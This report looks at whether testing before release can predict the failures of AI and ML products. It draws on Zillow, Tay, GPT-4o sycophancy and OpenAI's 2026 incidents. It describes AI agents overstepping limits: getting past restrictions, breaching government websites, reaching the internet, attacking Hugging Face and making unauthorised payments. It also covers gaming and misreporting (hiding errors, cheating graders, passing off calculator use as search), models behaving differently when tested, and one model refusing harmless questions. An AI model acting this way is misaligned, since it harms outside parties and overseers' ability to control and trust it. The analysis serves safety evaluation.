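*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated runs that built and tested code in August 2026. Success rates for the main version of teams' code had recovered from a five-year low. The data come from CircleCI, which sells the service that performs the runs, and they don't show how often the code failed after release.

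Even if AI-written changes are as safe as any others, making more of them will cause more outages. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly code changes more than doubled as it adopted AI, and the company reviewed its testing and rollback capacity. If one change in 1,000 causes a 20-minute outage, a team that makes 2,000 changes a month can expect 40 minutes of failure, just within the budget for a 99.9% target. At 4,400 changes, it can expect 88 minutes and will typically run out of budget about halfway through the month. Under Google's rule it would then have to stop releasing, so it would have to make each change about twice as safe to keep its new speed.

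## What companies reported after machine-learning products failed

A company whose machine-learning product fails often cannot trace the failure to a faulty line of code, so it has to explain what it believed before the release and why it was wrong. Companies' published accounts give some support to "learning from use" as a reason for release, because tests before release missed important faults. But some companies went ahead despite a warning, and in other cases nobody monitored the product closely enough to learn anything for months.

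### Zillow and the price of a house

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, made cash offers to owners, renovated the houses it bought and tried to resell them within months. Fortune (2021) quoted Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, acknowledging that this required accurate forecasts of house prices three to six months ahead. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had trusted its simulations of the business, which is the "good results" reason and is much like a trading firm trusting a backtest.

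In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow's home-buying service took in $1.17 billion, more than six times as much as a year earlier. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the service bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold only 3,032. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the service, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Inman (2021) reported that he also told investors the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible".

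Zillow (2021) reported that it had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought, presumably because it had already signed contracts to buy them. It planned to cut about a quarter of its staff, or roughly 1,600 people.

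A modest forecasting error could have caused such a loss. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reported that Zillow hoped to sell 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000 each. At that price, the quarter's 9,680 purchases would have cost about $3.9 billion, and overpaying by 8% would have cost about $310 million.

Buying more homes protects a company only against errors that differ from house to house. If the model's errors were independent and typically about 10%, the average error across 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. But if the model's forecast for the whole market is wrong, the same error affects every house, and buying more homes increases the loss.

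Any company that makes automatic offers on homes also has to worry about which offers people accept. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so a test on all the homes would find no bias in the model. If owners accept 60% of the high offers but only 20% of the low ones, then out of every 100 offers the company buys 30 homes at too high a price and 10 at too low a price, and overpays by an average of 2.5%.

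Zillow had some warning. In October 2021 it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, blaming a renovation backlog and "operational capacity constraints". The backlog was real, since Zillow also blamed it for lower sales than expected. When a house waits longer for repairs, its price must be forecast further ahead, so the backlog probably made forecasting harder. The division that included Zillow Offers had lost $254 million before tax in the first nine months of 2020, but a young business can lose money for many reasons, and managers could not have concluded from this loss alone that the forecasts were bad.

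Zillow could have limited the loss by buying fewer homes, even with the same forecasts. If it had bought 3,000 homes that quarter and overpaid at the same rate, it would have lost about $94 million on them instead of $304 million. But the business needed a large volume of sales to become profitable. Winding it down would still have taken several quarters, because Zillow would have had to find a buyer for every house after switching off the pricing model.

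The harm fell mainly on shareholders and employees, while people who sold their homes to Zillow for too much money benefited. In its *Letter to Shareholders* (2022), Zillow said it had "learned a lot" and now knew its customers better than ever. That may be true, but the most important lesson was that it couldn't forecast prices well enough, which it might have learned from a much smaller trial.

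### What Microsoft said only the public could teach it

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of users had worked together to make it post offensive words and images, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, wrote that staff had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" (quoted in Durusau, 2016, *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?*).

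Lee still defended public trials. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* quotes him as writing that Microsoft could not fully predict how people would misuse AI systems without learning from mistakes, and that doing AI right meant iterating "with many people and often in public forums".

He had a point, since a few testers could hardly have matched the ingenuity of thousands of hostile strangers. But Microsoft knew what kind of failure to expect and had missed only one way of causing it. It could have hired people to attack Tay in private, or had staff check the posts before anyone else saw them. Instead, people who had not agreed to help Microsoft with its research had to read the abuse.

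Microsoft made much the same argument in 2023, when it said that no laboratory could have revealed the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour. It found that very long conversations could confuse the model, and temporarily limited each conversation to five questions. Testers could probably have discovered this before release by holding long conversations themselves, though Microsoft may have needed a public release to learn that people would want to talk to a search engine for two hours.

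### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to make better use of people's feedback, remembered details and newer information. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a fault usually called sycophancy.

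OpenAI published two explanations of GPT-4o's sycophancy, a few days apart. In the first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked helpful alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

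Two changes to a model's training could each look fine in a separate trial but encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer and each change adds 0.6 points. The answer still loses 0.4 points with either change alone, but gains 0.2 points with both.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version mostly gave good results, and the small number of people who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, though, and the company's published guide to model behaviour discourages flattery.

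OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back the update because a few people were uneasy about it. They released it because users had liked it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people often enjoy flattery and the test would only have confirmed more precisely that they liked the new version.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, two days after everyone had received it, the company had learned from user feedback and its own monitoring that the updated model was too flattering. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

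OpenAI released the ChatGPT update in stages, but the stages were much too short. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so limiting the update to 5% of them until Sunday would have exposed at most about 25 million people. To notice the problem, OpenAI would still have had to read those users' complaints carefully instead of counting clicks.

Nobody knows how many people the update harmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it gave. Someone who really had an eating disorder might have got the same answer and pressed the thumbs-up button. OpenAI said that it had not focused on people who used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this use had become much more common within a year.

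A vague complaint from a tester should not always stop a release. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates and a third of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30), or about 23%, so they will usually be wrong. But delaying a change to a chatbot's personality by a few days does little harm, so a 23% chance of a serious fault affecting hundreds of millions of people is a good reason to wait.

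OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add a test for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These rules can only help with a fault that somebody senses before launch. ChatGPT later began mentioning goblins in its answers, also because of a reward signal with unexpected effects, and nobody seems to have sensed that problem beforehand.

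### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's best evidence for "learning from use" came from monitored use of a long-running model by its own staff, without a public release. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way past it.

In one case, OpenAI staff asked a model to take part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to report its results only inside the company. It instead followed the contest's instructions to publish the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in several record-breaking entries. The post did no obvious harm and may even have helped the other participants, but if it had done harm, OpenAI could not have undone it.

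OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour partly because they used shorter tasks, and the model was worse at retaining its instructions after working for a long time. Many of the company's safeguards also checked one action at a time, so a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something no one would have approved.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it until the user has looked at it. Staff then repeated a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since.

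This case supports "learning from use" better than any of the others. The tests had missed the failures, but the company noticed them and stopped before giving anyone else access. The lessons were also useful beyond these incidents, because models that did better on the new tests behaved more safely in later use. Exposure was small because only a limited number of staff used the model.

The evidence for the repairs is weaker than the evidence for the faults. OpenAI did not publish how often the model misbehaved before or after the repairs, so outsiders can't tell how much it improved. Repeating the tasks that went wrong is a sensible way to check a repair, but it can't show how the model will behave in new situations.

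The blogger Zvi praised OpenAI for its candour and for taking the model offline, but did not find any of the failures exactly unexpected. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection assembled by June 2026, already included 21 incidents that Anthropic had described in documents about its own models. The collection excluded tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of these incidents involved another company's models, so OpenAI could not have used them to predict exactly what its own model would do, but they were a good reason to watch it closely.

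### Nineteen cases, most of them found late

OpenAI turned out to have monitored that model much better than others. In July 2026, the company's agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI later set up a web page to disclose cases of misalignment, in which a model does something that its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

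*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's incident page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The four cases added that week were all from June, and OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September. In one, a model made an unauthorised payment with someone else's cryptocurrency. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission.

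The second model's written reasoning contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, but the model continued. OpenAI used another AI model to grade the work, and this grader marked some answers correct and others incorrect instead of consistently reporting the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, had warned in September about how such graders can affect training. If a grader does not detect a model's cheating, it rewards the model, which becomes more likely to cheat again.

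A grader can reward cheating more often than honest work even if it catches most of the cheating. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time, while cheating produces a correct-looking answer 60% of the time. The grader catches 70% of the cheats and gives them zero, the same score as an honest failure. Cheating then earns a reward in 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%, of attempts, almost twice as often as honest work. Training would teach the model to cheat in ways this grader tends to miss.

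Slow detection matters for "learning from use", because a company learns nothing from a failure until somebody notices it. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the dates of the best-documented case. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

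OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used a public address for reporting security problems, and the agency took about 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

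The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He also raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other Australian government systems may have been affected. The direct damage seems to have been small, but the agency could not protect its website against a weakness it didn't know about, and anyone else who found the weakness during those 83 days could have used it too.

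Gizmodo reports that outside researchers were the first to publicise one case of OpenAI's agents misbehaving on the internet. The company responded that it was "past time" for the industry to decide when and how to share such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports OpenAI published under its new reporting rules, in mid-September. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, all six incidents involved unreleased models, and they included hiding errors and misusing credentials.

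In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more incidents of rogue AI models, but that none was as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI classed two of the next four incidents as "critical". Altman may still have been right, because the earlier incidents included the attack on Hugging Face.

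The review counted nineteen cases among billions of runs. If there were two billion runs, the rate would be about one in 100 million, far too low for an ordinary trial to reveal. This supports OpenAI's view that tests can't reveal everything. However, many of those runs were probably short exercises in which a model had no opportunity to do harm, so the rate among long tasks with internet access would be much higher. The count also excludes any cases that the review failed to detect.

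These cases also complicate the advice to try out a model inside the company first. The public had no access to most of the systems, yet they affected an Australian agency, an AI company and the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet, none of whom had agreed to take part in a trial. An internal trial limits the risk to outsiders only if the company also limits what the model can access.

### Eleven days without training

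On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet, where it used a chatbot service. The company had relied on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

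OpenAI stopped that run and later suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break the system itself. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing how its agents behaved on American government websites that summer. In one case, the agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The timing makes it hard to tell how much the decision was due to the fault itself and how much to public pressure. OpenAI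 also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its development for two weeks that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the company, the safeguards it then announced were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also judged the cybersecurity risk from Astra "Critical", a level at which its own policy required a pause. Its managers were in a better position than they had been with GPT-4o, because the company had decided when it would pause before it knew which product would be delayed.

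### New failures and old warnings

Warnings are easy to find after a product has failed, and none of these companies has published a list of the warnings that were not followed by a failure. It is fairer to ask whether the people who approved a system had the warning when they approved it.

The GPT-4o update clearly fails this test, because OpenAI's managers knew the testers were uneasy and chose to trust the users' ratings. The September incident is nearly as clear a failure. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that one model sometimes got past its restrictions, and other agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had since strengthened its controls, so it had some grounds to think they would hold, but it had strong reasons to doubt any argument that assumed they would.

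The evidence about the June incidents was in OpenAI's own records, including one model's written doubts about its own conduct, but apparently nobody had read it. OpenAI later extended its monitoring for misalignment to all of its evaluations and all reinforcement learning, which is training that uses rewards. It would have been much better to learn from the models' behaviour at those stages than two or three months afterwards.

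Zillow and Microsoft knew in general what could go wrong. Zillow knew its forecasts might be inaccurate but not by how much, and Microsoft expected people to abuse Tay but did not foresee one way they would do it. OpenAI's long-running model came closest to failing in a new way, though the new part was mostly its persistence.

In most of these cases, the company already knew about the kind of failure but learned how severe it could be only after the product was in use. Such failures are easier to limit than "nobody could have predicted it" suggests. Zillow could have capped the number of homes it owned, and OpenAI could have kept the GPT-4o update to a small share of users for longer. After September, OpenAI cut its training and evaluation off from the live internet, which should limit the damage whatever a model attempts, if the barrier holds this time.

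The precaution of training a model only on stored copies of websites has a drawback. The model will first use the live internet when somebody puts it to work, and it may behave differently there. OpenAI will still have to learn about any differences from use, but it can begin with a few closely watched staff and very limited permissions.

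## Measurements of how much can be predicted before release

Companies often defend a release by saying that only use could have revealed a fault. Whether this is true depends largely on how common the fault is. Testers can find common faults before release and can now forecast some fairly rare ones, but almost any affordable trial will miss very rare faults. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers may miss common faults too.

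### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a company tests a system n times without a failure. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the rate that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

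p ≈ 3/n.

Under the "rule of three", a company that sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A company that has run 10,000 tests without a failure can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 3,333. If people then use the system 100 million times a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times a day. The real number might be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. The company would need 300 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

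Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

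Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. The margin of error on a count of k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k of the count, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, and Kalra later argued for releasing imperfect self-driving cars. But injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a company would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars injured people no more often than human drivers did. Waymo's record was therefore informative about injuries long before it included enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

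A company can run test conversations with a chatbot far more quickly than it can drive cars, so the number of tests is less of an obstacle. Making them realistic is harder. The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will do with the system, and a tester's invented questions seldom are, as the medical chatbot study showed. The rule also assumes that each test is independent, so a company that asks one question 10,000 times learns very little about how the chatbot will answer others.

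### Right once and right every time

Most published test scores measure how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared this with how often models are right every time. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups, each with four versions of the same task. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

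The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The researchers used the six answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this estimate, the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The actual figure was higher because mistakes clustered on certain questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong only some of the time. A tester who asks each question once will find the questions a model always gets wrong but often miss those it gets wrong occasionally.

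Small differences in single-try accuracy can matter a lot to a business that runs the same task all day. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on getting 16 in a row right, partly because it sometimes refused harmless questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their test is harder than everyday work and these scores don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, answering 91% of the original versions correctly. Still, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently is a good reason to repeat tests and vary their wording. Gupta (2025) found a similar weakness in agents in *ReliabilityBench*. Their success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when he reworded requests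 and added distractions, although he used only 20 tasks and models that are now old.

### What a staged rollout detects

A staged rollout uses real customers, so the company doesn't have to guess what they will do. The rollout still has to be large enough for a fault to occur and for somebody to notice it.

Suppose the first stage covers one million uses and a fault occurs once in a million. The chance that it occurs at least once is

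1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

If people report only a tenth of such faults, the company receives an average of one report per ten million uses. The chance of receiving at least one during the trial is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. The company would probably see nothing wrong and widen access. With 100 million uses a day, the fault would then occur about 100 times a day.

The company would need a trial of 30 million uses to have a 95% chance of at least one report, and it should expect about 30 faults in that trial. On average, the first report would come at the tenth occurrence, however rare the fault was. If better monitoring caught half of the faults instead of a tenth, the first report would come at the second occurrence.

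Finding a fault during a trial is worth giving out ten wrong opening hours. But if a single failure would be a disaster, the trial can detect the fault only by causing that disaster.

A trial without a disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model would enable a catastrophe once in a billion uses. A trial of one million uses would have a 99.9% chance of passing without incident, but at 100 million uses a day, its developer should expect a catastrophe about every ten days. For such failures, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for one, such as proof that the model lacks the access or ability to cause it.

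### Ordinary features are hard to predict too

The case for "learning from use" is much stronger for ordinary product features. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, reports that only about a third of the ideas the company put through randomised A/B tests improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made it worse. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), by Kohavi and Stefan Thomke, puts the success rate at only 10% to 20% at Google and Bing, where engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements.

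Capable people had chosen these ideas because they expected them to work. They also overlooked good ones. An employee at Bing suggested a small change to how ads displayed their headlines, but managers gave it such low priority that nobody tried it for months. When an engineer finally tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

A company that relied on its own judgement would therefore keep many features that did nothing or made the product worse. Running an experiment takes few resources by comparison, and the company can switch off a bad feature within minutes.

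But such experiments measure only what the company has chosen to count, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter users. They are also poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose each version has 100,000 users, and a new feature raises the number who are seriously harmed from 10 to 20. Even if every victim reports the harm, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

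### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to learn from real use before exposing users to a new model. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing forbidden sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI grades real conversations in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

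OpenAI tried to forecast how often behaviours would occur in four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The company used the results of that test in decisions about launches. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is little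 better than chance.

A much simpler forecast, that every behaviour would be as common as it had been with the previous model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average, largely because many rates had barely changed. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. A company most needs a forecast in those cases, but it can't know in advance which ones they will be.

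The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimated that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

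The simulation can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, an automated search of the replies found it. This is a single success, obtained in hindsight, and they knew of no other important new kind of misbehaviour in those releases to test. Even the GPT-5.4 forecasts were partly retrospective, because the researchers updated their method after the release, though they finalised the forecasts before looking at the results.

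OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour below that threshold could still occur up to 500 times a day in a service that handles 100 million messages a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

It also examines only the next reply, while the failures OpenAI reported in July 2026 came from a model working alone for very long periods. Simulating an agent is difficult because its actions change files and websites, and letting an untested model use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses for 120,000 coding tasks by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of earlier responses, a model asked to pick out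 the real version did no better than chance.

Deployment Simulation weakens the claim that a company must release a model to learn how it will behave, because much of that information can come from people's conversations with the previous model. But a company launching the first product of its kind has no such conversations to replay, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. Outsiders could also do some of this checking. Predictions based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent private data.

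### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A tester can measure how close each test came to failing, and so learn something about a rare failure without causing it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a bad answer the request's "elicitation probability". If a tester tries a hundred requests once each, all of them might receive safe answers, even though some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

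When millions of people use a model, much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample does. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

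−log Q(n) ≈ c · n^(−k),

where c and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose that the top 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4), and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^(−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3 (ignoring the minus sign), and the formula implies that it will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests. It will be 2.25 for the top 1 in 10,000 (a probability of about 1 in 180) and about 1.7 for the top 1 in 100,000 (roughly 1 in 50). A company that had never seen a request succeed more than once in a thousand attempts would therefore know to expect some to succeed about 2% of the time.

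To check the method, the researchers had a model write many thousands of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

Across all the sample sizes tested, the extreme-value method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. The extreme-value method underestimated the danger 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time. An underestimate may persuade a company to release something dangerous. Most of these forecasts concerned the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but can be extremely small. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key piece of the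 instructions, the average error was a factor of only about 1.5.

This method is better suited to disasters than a staged rollout, since it can provide a warning before the first one happens. But it works only for failures that someone has thought of and can detect automatically. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured, but going from 1,000 tests to 100 million uses a day is a 100,000-fold increase. They also drew the measured requests and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and no formula fitted to the old requests can account for that.

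### Models that recognise a test

All of these forecasts would be too optimistic if a model behaved better during tests than in real use. Newer models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 746 records from both. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best among that company's models.

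Many ordinary tests are even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records from six groups of existing tests, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of each group. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, which strongly supports replaying real conversations.

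A long record of clean tests could be misleading if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task out of 1,000, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. Only 100 of 10,000 tests would then provide any information about real use, and there would be a 90% chance that the model behaved well in all of those too. If it did, a company applying the rule of three to all 10,000 tests would conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 3,333, when the true rate was more than three times as high. The 100 unrecognised tests would justify only an upper limit of 3 in 100.

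This example assumes that the model acts on what it recognises, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic adjusted the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it less often mentioned being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said one would expect this if awareness of the test had partly caused the good behaviour. But some of the adjusted features concerned fictional or suspicious content in general, so the change may have affected more than the model's awareness of tests.

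Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem made similar adjustments to several open-weight models in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025). When they made QwQ more aware of being tested, the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks rose from 36% to 56%, perhaps because a model that takes a task for an exercise treats the harm as imaginary. Qwen3's rate rose from 20% to 42% when they made it less aware. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. A company may not know the size or even the direction of the effect, so it can't apply a standard correction to its test results.

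A model can recognise a test without saying so, which makes its written remarks an unreliable check on whether it knows it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison of two versions of Claude Opus by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for the older one. Yet it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. The unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that awareness was falling. The trend isn't the same for every model, as Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

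Making tests more like real use will solve only part of the problem. The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model could reasonably suspect that such a task was a test, however realistic the details, and a company has no past conversations of that kind to replay. At least once, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

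## What current rules ask before a frontier model is released

Testing can't rule out a rare disaster, so whoever writes release rules has to decide how much evidence is enough and who judges it. Current rules mostly leave both decisions to the company that wants to release the model, though some of its reasons for release satisfy the rules more easily than others.

### What three companies promise

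The main company policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. No law required the companies to adopt them in this form, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own as voluntary.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 (September 2025) |
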